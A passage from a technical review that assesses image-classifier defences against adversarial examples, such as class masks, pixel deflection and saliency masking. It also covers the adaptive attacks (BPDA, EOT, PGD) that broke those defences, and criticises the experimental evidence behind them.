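The experiments used VGG16, a standard convolutional classifier, and FGSM as the only attack. They covered four two-class problems: 0s and 1s from MNIST, trousers and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST (small grey images), photographs of cats and dogs, and pictures of blood cells with and without malaria parasites. The paper also lists CIFAR-10 but gives no results for it. The thresholds were tuned for each dataset, but the paper doesn't give their values or the $\epsilon$ used for FGSM.

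Chattopadhyay and colleagues first compared the two regions using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For individual pictures, the average SSIM was about 0.2 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on cats and dogs. For the class-level regions, it was between −0.002 and 0.004 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 0.09 on cats and dogs. They give no figures for malaria. The low values suggest that the regions differ, but SSIM also depends on brightness and contrast, so it does not measure how many pixels the regions share. The fraction of the RoA that lies inside the RoI would have been more informative.

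To test the defence, they measured accuracy on the clean pictures and on FGSM versions of them. They then blocked the masked pixels in the clean pictures and measured accuracy on the blocked pictures before and after running FGSM on them.

| Source class → target class | Clean | Clean, blocked | Attacked | Blocked, then attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 0 → 1 | 100% | 93.75% | 90.62% | 100% |
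| MNIST: 1 → 0 | 100% | 96.88% | 96.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST: trousers → pullover | 100% | 96.88% | 90.62% | 90.62% |
| Fashion-MNIST: pullover → trousers | 100% | 96.88% | 96.85% | 100% |
| Cats → dogs | 98.97% | 85.35% | 3.47% | 3.49% |
| Dogs → cats | 99.87% | 99.89% | 7.37% | 2.67% |
| Malaria: infected → uninfected | 99.79% | 99.68% | 5.85% | 46.11% |
| Malaria: uninfected → infected | 99.21% | 99.56% | 7.55% | 45.06% |

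The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST rows provide little evidence about the defence, because the attack barely worked to begin with. The test sets also seem very small, since the percentages are all multiples of 1/32, apart from two entries of 96.85% that look like misprints of 96.88%. If each class had 32 pictures, the largest improvement, from 90.62% to 100%, was three pictures. In three of the four rows, accuracy on the blocked pictures was higher after the attack than before it, which is hard to explain except as noise or a badly aimed attack.

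The attack worked on the cat and dog images, and blocking failed to defend against it. Blocking lowered clean accuracy on cats by almost 14 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.02 points. On dogs, it lowered accuracy under attack. A shared mask was likely to work poorly on photographs like these. The mask may have covered the animal in some pictures, or the classifier may have reacted to the mask's shape, as Jain and colleagues found with black patches.

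The defence clearly succeeds only on Malaria, where accuracy under attack rises by about 40 and 38 points and clean accuracy barely changes. Each picture shows a single blood cell, which probably makes positions easier to compare between pictures. Even so, both scores under attack remain below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

### What a threshold on the size of change selects

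Because FGSM changes every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by $\epsilon$, a threshold below $\epsilon$ would, if nothing else happened, put nearly the whole picture in the RoA, and a threshold above it would leave the RoA empty. The differences that remain come mostly from clipping, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. For a grey picture, the size of the change at pixel $i$ is

$$|\delta_i|=\begin{cases}\min(\epsilon,\,1-x_i) & \text{if the attack brightens the pixel,}\\ \min(\epsilon,\,x_i) & \text{if the attack darkens it.}\end{cases}$$

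With $\epsilon=0.1$, a mid-grey pixel changes by 0.1 in either direction. A black pixel changes by 0.1 if the attack brightens it, but not at all if the attack darkens it, because its value is clipped at 0. A threshold of 0.09 would therefore select every mid-grey pixel but only some of the black and white ones, so the selection depends more on the picture's brightness than on where the attack does its damage. In a colour picture, the size of the change also depends on how many of the three colour values were clipped.

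In photographs, few pixels are close to black or white, so the RoA should cover most of the picture. The set $\bar U V$ is then roughly everything outside the RoI, and the RoA has little effect on which pixels are blocked. In the earlier linear example, the set to block would be the 990 light pixels with or without the RoA.

A better measure would follow the original definition and estimate each pixel's effect on the wrong label. For a small change, that effect is about the size of the change times the size of the gradient. FGSM changes every pixel by nearly the same amount, so differences in effect depend almost entirely on the size of the gradient, which FGSM discards when it takes the sign.

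### Choosing the mask requires the true label

In the experiments, each picture receives the mask for its true class, so a cat gets the cats-to-dogs mask both before and after the attack. A defender doesn't know the true class. The classifier labels an attacked cat as a dog, and a defender who relies on that label will apply the mask for dogs. With ten classes, there are 90 ordered pairs of source and target to choose from. A defender could block the union of all the masks instead, but this would remove more of each picture, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test it.

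Using the true label to choose the mask also weakens the malaria result. Suppose the mask for infected cells, by its shape alone, biases the classifier towards "infected", and the mask for uninfected cells biases it towards "uninfected". Accuracy under attack would then rise in both classes even if the masks removed nothing that the attack depended on. A simple control would be to apply each mask to images of the other class. If the mask for infected cells also made the classifier label uninfected cells as infected, the gain would come from the mask's shape.

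Another problem is that the masks come from the same clean and attacked test pictures used to measure accuracy. The paper also recommends choosing $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to maximise clean accuracy and weaken the attack as much as possible. Without a separate set of pictures for the final measurement, some of the improvement may come from fitting the masks to the test pictures.

### Attacking after the block

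In real use, the attacker alters the picture first and the defence blocks pixels afterwards. In the experiment, FGSM runs on pictures that are already blocked. It can change the blocked pixels too, and the defence does not block them again before classification. The last column of the table therefore measures how easily FGSM fools the classifier on pictures that contain a constant patch, not the benefit of deleting a perturbation.

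This could make the defence look worse than it is, since blocking the pixels a second time would remove whatever the attack had added there. It also means the malaria gain needs another explanation. A pixel set to 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which limits the changes an attacker can make. The patch may also have changed the scores in a way that weakened a single gradient step. If so, PGD, which takes many small steps, would probably regain much of the attack's lost effectiveness.

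Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test the complete defence against an adaptive attack. Such an attack would be easy to build, because the mask is fixed and known in advance. The attacker would treat the blocking step as part of the classifier and run PGD on the combination. The gradient at the blocked pixels would then be zero, so PGD would change only the kept pixels, including those in $UV$.

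Nor did they test directly whether the attack depends on $\bar U V$, by restoring the clean values there alone.

### Evidence on where attacks act

Other work gives some support to the claim that attacks rely on regions the classifier did not need. *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs* (2021) found that the regions that mattered for classifying the original image were usually different from those that pushed the adversarial image towards the target class. The attack tended to take regional features that were unimportant for the original class and make them important for the target class.

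The class activation maps of Xu and colleagues suggest the opposite, but their classification of perturbations may explain part of the disagreement. Some perturbations mainly suppress the true label, some mainly promote the target, and others do both. An attack that suppresses "cat" is likely to alter the cat, while one that promotes "dog" may make use of the background. With only two classes, lowering the probability of one raises the other's, so an attacker can use both methods. If the background is blocked, the attacker can still suppress the true label by altering the object.

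### Later work by the same group

*Robust AI*, a doctoral thesis (Chattopadhyay, 2023), presents the method again with the same tables. It describes the defence as useful for unseen pictures from the same distribution as the training data, but adds no experiment on such pictures. Tests on more datasets, networks and attacks remain future work. There appears to be no published independent replication.

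The group's later defences deal with adversarial patches, visible squares that replace part of a picture. In *DefensiveDR*, Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023) no longer use a class mask. One version of the defence applies singular value decomposition, which writes each colour layer of a picture as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. It keeps only enough of the largest patterns to preserve between 90% and 99% of the total. They choose the exact share by testing on a mixture of clean and patched pictures, allowing clean accuracy to fall by less than 2%. They report that accuracy under two patch attacks on ImageNet rose from 38.8% to 66.2%.

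The paper keeps the older assumption that attacks cannot sit on the important features. It argues that attacks have to be imperceptible, but the patches it tests are visible and up to 50 pixels wide. In one of the two attacks, the experimenters always place the patch in the upper right corner, away from most objects. The paper also states that knowing about the defence will not help an attacker, but this is an assumption of its threat model, and supporting it would require testing an adaptive attack.

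*ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) combines dimension reduction with a search for outliers, and reports that this raised accuracy from 39.26% to 79.1% under one of the same patch attacks. A patch is better suited to removal than an FGSM perturbation because the whole attack is in one place.

### Weak positions shared by all classes

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Where to be Adversarial Perturbations Added?*, also looked for positions that are weak across many pictures, but without dividing the pictures into classes. They avoid the problem with FGSM described above by measuring gradients. They note that the size of the gradient often becomes irrelevant to the attack itself under an L-infinity budget, and so average it over a set of pictures $X$ and the $K$ colour channels:

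$$g(i,j)=\frac{1}{K|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{\partial L(\theta,x,y)}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right| .$$

Here $L$ is the loss. A high value of $g(i,j)$ means the loss is usually sensitive to the pixel at that position, whatever the picture shows.

To test whether these positions are weak, they attacked ImageNet pictures with PGD, using 1,000 steps and $\epsilon=0.031$. They then copied part of each adversarial picture into the clean one, either the positions with the highest $g$ or those with the lowest. On three classifiers, and for both L2 and L-infinity attacks, the perturbation did more damage at the high-gradient positions. This shows which part of a finished attack does the most damage but, as with any fixed attack, it doesn't show that the other positions are safe.

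One position in a photograph can be more vulnerable to attack than its neighbour, even though the object could be anywhere. Hwang and colleagues link this to how the network connects to its input. Some layers skip positions, so certain pixels have more routes to the output than others. This pattern is a property of the network, like the untrained weights on the MNIST border, so it can hold across unrelated pictures.

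They used this to create weak positions deliberately. Their module sits in front of the classifier and reads only one pixel in every block of four, then reconstructs the full picture $F(x)$ from those pixels. The classifier receives a mixture of the reconstruction and the original:

$$\lambda F(x)+(1-\lambda)x .$$

At $\lambda=1$ the classifier receives only the reconstruction, and three quarters of the pixels have no effect on the output. Hwang and colleagues compared the quarter of positions that the module reads with the quarter that has the highest $g$. They measured overlap as the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random quarters would overlap by about 14%. On ResNet-101 the overlap was 12.5% without the module and 93.1% at $\lambda=0.4$, while clean accuracy fell only from 77.4% to 76.3%. At $\lambda=1$ the overlap was 100% and accuracy was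 69.1%.

The defence then shifts each incoming picture by one pixel. The attack has concentrated its changes on the pixels that the module would have read, but after the shift the module reads their neighbours instead. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the shift loses little of the clean picture. The effect is close to removing each attacked pixel and replacing it with the one beside it.

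The defence worked very well against attacks that ignored the shift. Under PGD with an L2 budget, accuracy on ImageNet was 68.8%, compared with 20.9% for the best of three earlier defences. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 89.0% and 89.5% under five different attacks, compared with 94.6% for the undefended classifier on clean pictures. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it was between 65.0% and 65.7%, compared with 73.6%.

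Hwang and colleagues call this a weak attack scenario because the attacker knows all the network's parameters but not the defence. They leave adaptive attacks to future work and suggest choosing at random among several modules, reading patterns and classifiers. The code for *Where to be Adversarial Perturbations Added?* includes an attack designed for random defences, but the paper gives no results for it.

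An attacker who knows about a fixed shift can defeat it with existing methods by shifting the clean picture, running PGD on the result and shifting it back. The perturbation is the same size as before but now falls on the pixels that the module will read, so the defence is no stronger than the network without the shift, except at the picture's edge.

Choosing the shift at random would not help much either. At $\lambda=1$, the reading grid has four possible positions, each using a separate set of pixels. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can add a full-strength perturbation for each set to the same picture. Under an L2 budget, the four perturbations must share the allowed length, so each gets half of it if they are equally long.

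## Pixel deflection: disturbing the background more than the object

A mask shared by many photographs will cover the background in some and the object in others. A defence can avoid this problem by locating the object in each photograph separately. Pixel deflection, a well-known example, uses an importance map to find the object, then changes background pixels more often than object pixels. It builds on a simpler method that crops the photograph to the object.

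### Cropping to the object

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo et al., 2015) applies the classifier to a region of the picture instead of the whole. Luo and colleagues named the method after the fovea, the part of the retina that sees fine detail. One version crops the picture to a box around the object and scales the crop back up to the size the classifier expects. The box comes from annotations made by hand, which a defence wouldn't have for a new picture. Other versions use three or ten crops, or choose the crop with a saliency map.

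Cropping can weaken an attack by deleting the perturbation outside the box and, when the crop is rescaled, distorting what remains. Luo and colleagues mainly emphasise the distortion. A network trained on ImageNet recognises an object at many sizes and positions, but they suggest that an adversarial pattern loses much of its effect once it moves or changes size.

They report that accuracy after cropping was almost as high as without the perturbation. They also found that, after the crop around the object, the perturbation had to be 5.0 to 25.9 times as large to cause an error. This range covers six comparisons and counts only pictures that the network classified correctly both before and after cropping.

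In another test, they computed the perturbation through the crop, to target the cropped picture, and then shifted the crop. The perturbation now had to be 3.0 to 18.2 times larger to cause an error. This attack is only partly adaptive, because the attacker knew about the original crop but not the shift. An attacker who expected the shift could have allowed for it.

The shift test also suggests that much of the benefit of cropping may come from moving the perturbation out of place rather than from deleting the background. A shifted crop presumably shows much of the same area, so the shift deletes little of the perturbation, yet it produced between half and four fifths of the increase from cropping to the object. The comparison is rough because the two tests start from different attacks.

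The attacks in these experiments were FGSM and L-BFGS, an early method that searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* noted that foveation had not yet been shown to work against stronger attacks.

### Replacing pixels with their neighbours

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) agreed with Luo and colleagues that a classifier needs some regions more than others, but saw two drawbacks in removing the background. The defence has to locate the object, and the classifier loses useful context. For example, aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, and most classifiers are less confident about an aeroplane when the sky is removed. Prakash and colleagues therefore changed a small random sample of pixels and left the rest of the background in place.

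The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute an importance map that gives every pixel a value $v$ between 0 and 1.
2. Pick a pixel at random, with every pixel equally likely.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no larger than $v$, leave the pixel alone.
4. Otherwise, overwrite the pixel with the value of another pixel, picked at random from a small square around it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $K$ times, then run a denoising filter over the whole picture.

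Once the procedure has picked a pixel, the chance of changing it is $1-v$. A pixel on the dog's head with a map value of 0.9 changes 10% of the time, and a pixel on the lawn with a value of 0.2 changes 80% of the time.

The choice of replacement value made a large difference to accuracy. With a window size of 10, accuracy averaged over six attacks was 87.5% when the new value came from a random neighbour, 72.3% when it was the average of the neighbourhood, and about 64% when it was the neighbourhood's darkest or brightest value. A random neighbour's value already occurs in that part of the picture, so it is less likely to stand out as a speck.

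### Where attacks make their changes

Pixel deflection disturbs the background more than the object because most attacks search the whole picture for useful changes, regardless of where the object is. For several attacks, Prakash and colleagues averaged the location of the perturbation over many pictures and compared it with the average location of the most salient object. They concluded that most attacks ignore the content of the picture, and they expect this particularly of attacks under an L-infinity budget.

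These averages show where an attack changes the picture, but not which changes cause the error. Changes to the object could still cause much of it, as the C&W examples of Xu and colleagues suggest. Prakash and colleagues could have tested this directly by restoring the clean background behind an attacked object, but they did not report doing so.

### The robust activation map

Prakash and colleagues build the importance map from class activation maps, each computed for one label. Using only the highest-scoring label would be risky, because after a successful attack the defence would protect the regions that support the wrong label.

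Their solution relies on the other labels near the top of the list. They found that an attack that changes the top label tends to leave the rest of the top few in place. In 38% of cases, the label predicted for the attacked picture had been the second choice for the clean one. ImageNet has a thousand labels, many of them close relatives such as "Indian elephant" and "African elephant", and a map for either elephant will point to much the same area. The defence therefore takes the five highest-scoring labels $c_1,\dots,c_5$ and averages their maps, with a weight that halves at each rank:

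$$\widehat M(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{M_{c_i}(x,y)}{2^i}.$$

It then divides the result by its largest value, so the map peaks at 1. Prakash and colleagues call this the robust activation map.

The wrong label still gets the most weight. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so the top label has about 52% of the total. If the true label has dropped to second place, it has about 26%. The top label can have even more influence than this, because the defence normalises only the combined map, and a label with a very high score tends to have larger values in its own map.

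The averaging works best when the wrong label is similar to the true one. An untargeted attack is more likely to produce a similar label because it accepts any wrong one. But the paper's supplementary material includes attacked pictures with confident and unrelated labels, such as a warplane labelled a flatworm with a score of 0.99 and a Labrador labelled a tarantula with 0.98. Prakash and colleagues reported no results for targeted attacks because they considered these harder to produce and easier to defend against. An attacker who knows the rule can also try to manipulate the map.

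### Wavelet denoising

Copying pixels adds noise, and the attack has added some already. To reduce both, the defence converts the picture to a colour format that separates brightness from colour, applies a wavelet transform, shrinks the coefficients and rebuilds the picture. The shrinking rule, soft thresholding, is

$$Q(c)=\mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(0,\,|c|-T).$$

Soft thresholding with a threshold $T$ of 0.05 changes a coefficient of 0.03 to zero and a coefficient of 0.30 to 0.25. The front end of Marzi and colleagues uses hard thresholding, which also sets small coefficients to zero but leaves large ones unchanged. Prakash and colleagues found that hard thresholding reduced accuracy on clean pictures to 39.5%, compared with 98.9% for soft thresholding, which they chose.

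That version, BayesShrink, adapts the threshold to the picture, using approximately $T=\sigma^2/\sigma_x$. Here $\sigma$ sets how much noise to remove, and $\sigma_x$ measures how much the coefficients vary within one band of the wavelet transform. The threshold is low where the coefficients vary a lot, because the picture probably has real detail there.

### Recovered accuracy

The main experiment used ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, with 100 rounds of deflection. Before any attack, ResNet-50 classified 76% of the full sample correctly. Prakash and colleagues kept only those pictures, so accuracy on clean pictures without the defence is 100% by construction. Because the defence is random, they also ran it ten times on each picture and took the majority label.

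JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes the pixels that most raise the target label's score while lowering the scores of other labels. Luo and colleagues also used L-BFGS. The size column gives the normalised L2 size of the perturbation.

| Attack | No defence | Vote of ten runs | One run | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 0 |
| C&W | 4.8% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.04 |
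| JSMA | 25.5% | 97.0% | 91.5% | 0.02 |
| L-BFGS | 12.1% | 91.6% | 88.0% | 0.02 |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 0.02 |
| IFGSM | 14.1% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0.03 |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 81.5% | 79.9% | 0.05 |

The results on two other classifiers, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, were similar. Larger perturbations were harder to undo. Accuracy with the vote fell from 81.5% to 70.4% when FGSM's perturbation grew from 0.05 to 0.12, and from 83.7% to 72.5% when IFGSM's grew from 0.03 to 0.09.

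Prakash and colleagues call these white-box attacks because the attacker can see the classifier's weights. But the attacker did not take the defence into account, so in this report's terms they are fixed attacks. Prakash and colleagues also left out PGD, which they said does not scale well to large images.

### How much the map contributed

One set of results shows the share of successfully attacked pictures that returned to the correct label as each part of the defence was added.

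| Defence | FGSM | IFGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deflection, no map | 73.5% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Deflection with the map | 74.6% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 95.2% |
| Deflection with the map, then wavelet denoising | 76.9% | 92.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |

On average, random deflection alone recovered 86.5% of the labels. The map added 1.5 points and denoising another 2.6. Against DeepFool, the map made the result very slightly worse. So very little of the defence's success comes from its central idea of sparing the object and disturbing the background.

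Even these small differences are uncertain. The paper gives the number of pictures as 1,000 in one place and 10,000 in another, and if it was 1,000, a difference of one point would be fewer than ten pictures. The figures also don't match the main table very well. If the defence didn't affect pictures that were already classified correctly, the accuracies in that table imply a recovery rate of about 81% for IFGSM, not 92.7%. The two experiments probably used perturbations of different sizes.

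In a separate comparison, denoising without deflection restored accuracy to only 40.6% under FGSM and 31.2% under IFGSM, compared with 79.7% and 82.4% for deflection without denoising. Under C&W, either step alone gave 95.4%, so that attack was evidently easy to undo.

In *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (2019), Kou, Lee and colleagues later left the map out of their experiments because it made no significant difference. This is limited evidence against the map, because they used the small pictures of MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the object fills much of the frame. Prakash and colleagues had designed the method for large photographs with plenty of background.

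### Too few pixels to delete an attack

A 299 by 299 picture has 89,401 pixels, so 100 deflections can change at most 0.11% of them. FGSM alters almost every pixel, so about 99.9% of its perturbation remains after deflection. Deflection can't be working by deleting the attack, because deleting 0.1% of the light pixels in the earlier linear example would have had almost no effect on the score.

Varying the number of deflections supports the same conclusion. Under FGSM, with the complete defence, accuracy was 75.7% with ten deflections, 79.7% with 100, 71.7% with 1,000 and 69.1% with 10,000. Ten deflections were nearly as good as 100, although they alter only about one pixel in 9,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 removes up to ten times as much of the perturbation, yet fewer pictures recovered their labels. Some of this loss comes from damage to the picture itself, but accuracy on clean pictures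 fell by only 3.4 points over the same range, compared with 8.0 under attack.

A better explanation is that the attacks were fragile. DeepFool and C&W look for very small perturbations, so they tend to leave the picture just past the boundary between two labels. A little noise can push such a picture back across the boundary, while a clean picture, which usually lies further from any boundary, keeps its label. This would explain why larger perturbations were harder to undo and why the position of the noise hardly mattered. It also suggests that an attacker could beat the defence by pushing the picture further past the boundary.

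Kou and colleagues found that deflection reduces accuracy on clean pictures much more when the pictures are small. In their MNIST experiments with the FGSM attack, a vote over 100 random versions of each picture recovered 24% of the attacked 8s but correctly labelled only 78% of the clean 8s. They used hundreds of deflections on each 784-pixel picture. With enough deflections, clean and attacked pictures of the same digit produced similar spreads of scores, including similar mistakes. They trained a small second classifier to recognise these spreads, using only clean pictures. Compared with majority voting, this raised accuracy on MNIST by 1.7 points for clean pictures and 5.9 for attacked ones.

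### The 2018 break

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested pixel deflection against an attacker who knows both the classifier and the defence. They used the code that Prakash and colleagues released, and attacked ImageNet pictures using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, or about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe this as a stricter limit than the original paper considered.

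The attack reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. A targeted version, with target labels chosen at random, succeeded 97% of the time. Because the defence gives a different result on each run, an attempt counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target label nine times out of ten.

They also argued that the original threat model, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence, was too weak to be useful. Carlini and Wagner had introduced it as an extreme case, to show that some defences failed even against this attacker. A serious attacker will consider that there may be a defence and try to get around it. The same note tested another defence from the same conference, which cleans the picture with a trained network, and reduced its accuracy to 0% as well.

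The result suggests that the defence as published offers little protection against this attack. The attack almost always produces a randomly chosen label, even with fresh noise each time, so it has pushed the picture well past the decision boundary. The noise that undid the fixed attacks is then too small to move the picture back across.

### Approximating a missing gradient

PGD requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, but a defence may include a step that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. A larger change, to 0.56, would make the pixel 0.6 and might well change the label, but the gradient doesn't reflect this.

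The attacker can get round this with a technique known as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let $g$ be the defence and $J(z)$ the loss when the classifier receives the picture $z$. The attacker first runs the real defence and computes the loss on $g(x)$. To work backwards from the loss to the picture, the attacker then pretends that the defence was some smooth function $h$ that behaves much like $g$:

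$$\nabla_x J(g(x))\;\approx\;\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_z J(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

If the defence changes the picture only slightly, $h(x)=x$ is often close enough. Its derivative is the identity, so the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the defended picture. In the rounding example, that gradient shows which way to move the pixel, and with enough steps the pixel will move until it rounds to the next tenth. For other operations, the attacker may need a closer substitute. *One Man's Trash Is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) proposes a defence containing a sign function, and tests that defence by replacing the function's jump from −1 to 1 with a smooth curve.

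Athalye and Carlini applied BPDA to the replacement step in pixel deflection, which Prakash and colleagues had described as non-differentiable. This was a small obstacle, because once the random choices are fixed, the step only copies some pixel values over others. The derivative of an overwritten pixel is 1 with respect to the neighbour it copies and 0 with respect to its original value. The output can jump suddenly only when the attack alters the map enough to flip the decision to change a pixel or leave it.

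### Averaging over the defence's randomness

A random defence creates a different difficulty, because a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. The usual answer comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which introduced expectation over transformation (EOT). Its original purpose was to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. The method looks for one perturbation that works on average over all the transformations $t$ that might occur:

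$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\big[J\big(t(x+\delta)\big)\big].$$

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that early adversarial examples tended to lose their effect when the picture was rotated or shifted. Luo and colleagues had relied on the same weakness. EOT removes this weakness by including the transformations in the attack.

In practice the attacker draws $m$ random versions of the defence, computes the gradient for each and takes the average:

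$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x J\big(t_j(x+\delta)\big).$$

Averaging tends to cancel the differences between runs and keep what they have in common. With $m$ independent draws, the random error in the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so 100 draws make it ten times smaller. The computation grows in proportion to $m$. One test in *One Man's Trash* used 500 draws for each estimate of the gradient. If a defence is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA within each draw.

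Athalye and Carlini mention only BPDA for pixel deflection. Any one pixel keeps its value on about 99.9% of runs, so there is little randomness to average over. PGD also takes many steps, so some averaging happens anyway if the attacker draws new random choices at each step.

### Where the successful perturbation lay

Athalye and Carlini's attack could change every pixel by up to 4/255, and they did not report which pixels mattered. Their result therefore doesn't show that an attacker can succeed by changing only the object. The perturbation may have depended mainly on the background, which pixel deflection leaves almost entirely in place. A defence that deleted the whole background would pose a different problem for an attacker, and they did not test one.

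The break is consistent with the observation that ordinary attacks spread over the whole picture, but it shows that this observation was not enough to build a defence on. Disturbing a thousandth of the pixels leaves an informed attacker nearly the whole picture to work with.

To test whether a successful perturbation depended on the background, an experimenter could restore the clean picture's pixels wherever the map has low values. The experimenter would have to choose those pixels using the clean picture's map, since the attack may have altered the adversarial picture's map.

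Prakash and colleagues objected that an attacker could beat foveation's crop by placing the perturbation inside the box. They argued that random deflection avoids this problem because it is not restricted to one region. But their map makes changes to the object rare, so a perturbation placed there is disturbed even less than one in the background. Phan, Xie and colleagues (2019) used this reasoning to design the attack in *CAG*. It concentrates the perturbation on the areas that the class activation map marks as important, because defences such as pixel deflection can't alter those areas much without causing errors of their own.

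### Later evaluations

*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) ranked pixel deflection as the most robust of the defences it compared on ImageNet, even though the method had already been broken. It also reported 100% accuracy for the underlying model with the defence off, but only because the misclassified pictures were left out. Such a ranking has little value if the figures come from attacks that ignore the defence.

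Similar defences have fared no better against adaptive attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) tested JPEG compression, which Prakash and colleagues had used as a baseline for their denoising step. Under BPDA and EOT, with the same budget of 4/255, accuracy was 0% on all four classifiers. Accuracy with BaRT, which applies random combinations of image transformations, also fell close to zero. *DRIFT* reports 60.19% accuracy for its own defence on one of the classifiers under adaptive PGD, though a stronger attack could still lower that figure.

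At the 2025 national convention of the Information Processing Society of Japan, 項, 張 and 櫻井 presented *微細粒度な画像防御の探究* ("An exploration of fine-grained image defence"), which tested pixel deflection on several types of picture and attack. They found that it gave partial protection. How much depended on the number of deflections, the size of the neighbourhood and the picture, with stronger protection for highly textured pictures than for simple ones. Their abstract gives no accuracy figures and mentions no adaptive attack, so it is not evidence against the 2018 result.

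The difference between textured and simple pictures fits the idea that deflection works by adding noise. In a clear sky, a pixel and its neighbour have almost the same value, so replacing one with the other changes very little. In grass or fur, the neighbour is often much lighter or darker, so the same number of deflections disturbs the picture more. Copying a neighbour may therefore have the least effect in plain backgrounds, where a defender would most like to remove an attack.

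## Masking and reweighting with saliency maps

Pixel deflection changes only about a thousandth of a picture's pixels, so it is a weak test of whether an attack depends on the background. Several later defences compute an importance map for each picture and suppress the whole low-scoring area, either just before classification or in the training pictures. This removes far more of the perturbation, but mistakes in the map also do more harm, so it matters whether the map is computed from the clean picture or the attacked one.

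### Three masks built from Grad-CAM

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, a paper for an AAAI summer symposium, compared three ways of turning a Grad-CAM map into a mask:

- **The binary mask** sets a pixel to zero unless its map value exceeds 80% of the map's average.
- **The blurred mask** mixes the picture with a blurred copy of itself, so that low-scoring areas lose their detail but keep their general colour.
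- **The difference mask** compares the map of the small network under test with the map of a stronger one, ResNet-50. It darkens the pixels that matter more to the small network than to ResNet-50.

The difference mask suppresses pixels that the tested classifier uses, so it can't test whether attacks alter pixels the classifier hardly needs.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and other damage. Wang and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on the ordinary pictures, retrained it on each masked set, and attacked the resulting networks with FGSM and PGD.

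All the masks, including those for the test sets, came from clean pictures, so the defence never had to find the unimportant pixels in an attacked picture. It is unclear from the paper whether the attacks started from masked or unmasked test pictures. If they started from masked ones, the defence used information that a real defender wouldn't have, and the attack could alter the area the mask had just cleared. If they started from unmasked ones, masking only served to prepare the training data.

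Wang and colleagues report clean accuracy only as training curves. On CIFAR-10, the training and validation accuracy curves lie roughly between 70% and 80% with the binary mask, 86% and 96% with the blurred mask, and 85% and 92% with the difference mask. The binary mask seems to have removed a good deal of useful information, even though the network could adapt to masked images during training.

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was as follows, with L-infinity budgets on a scale from 0 to 1:

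| Attack and mask | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no mask | 28.26% | 11.80% | 7.94% | 9.56% |
| FGSM, difference mask | 30.37% | 11.91% | 8.29% | 10.66% |
| PGD, no mask | 8.97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, blurred mask | 10.06% | 10.17% | 10.31% | 9.89% |
| PGD, difference mask | 8.26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues present the blurred mask's result under PGD as the largest improvement, but guessing among ten classes also gives 10% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the blurred mask scored about 1%, which also matches guessing. Accuracy stayed flat as the attack budget grew tenfold, although a working attack should do more damage with a larger budget. A classifier that gave almost every attacked picture the same label would produce this pattern.

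The difference mask raised accuracy under FGSM by at most about two points and gave no real protection against PGD. The paper reports the binary mask's results only in a bar chart and a description. According to the description, accuracy rose under FGSM at every budget, but under PGD only at the smallest ones. These results are not good evidence that masking protects a classifier.

### A follow-up based on LIME

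In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) replace Grad-CAM with LIME, which hides parts of a picture at random, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. They flag a pixel as "spurious" if LIME gives it a high score that a reference network doesn't support, if the classifier's gradient there is very large, or if its LIME score is unstable. During training, they set the flagged pixels to zero, penalise large gradients there, and add FGSM examples.

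This method is closer to defences that delete high-scoring pixels than to those that remove unimportant ones. The paper reports substantial gains in robustness, but FGSM training can raise robustness by itself, so the masking may not have contributed to them.

The paper also derives a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the label:

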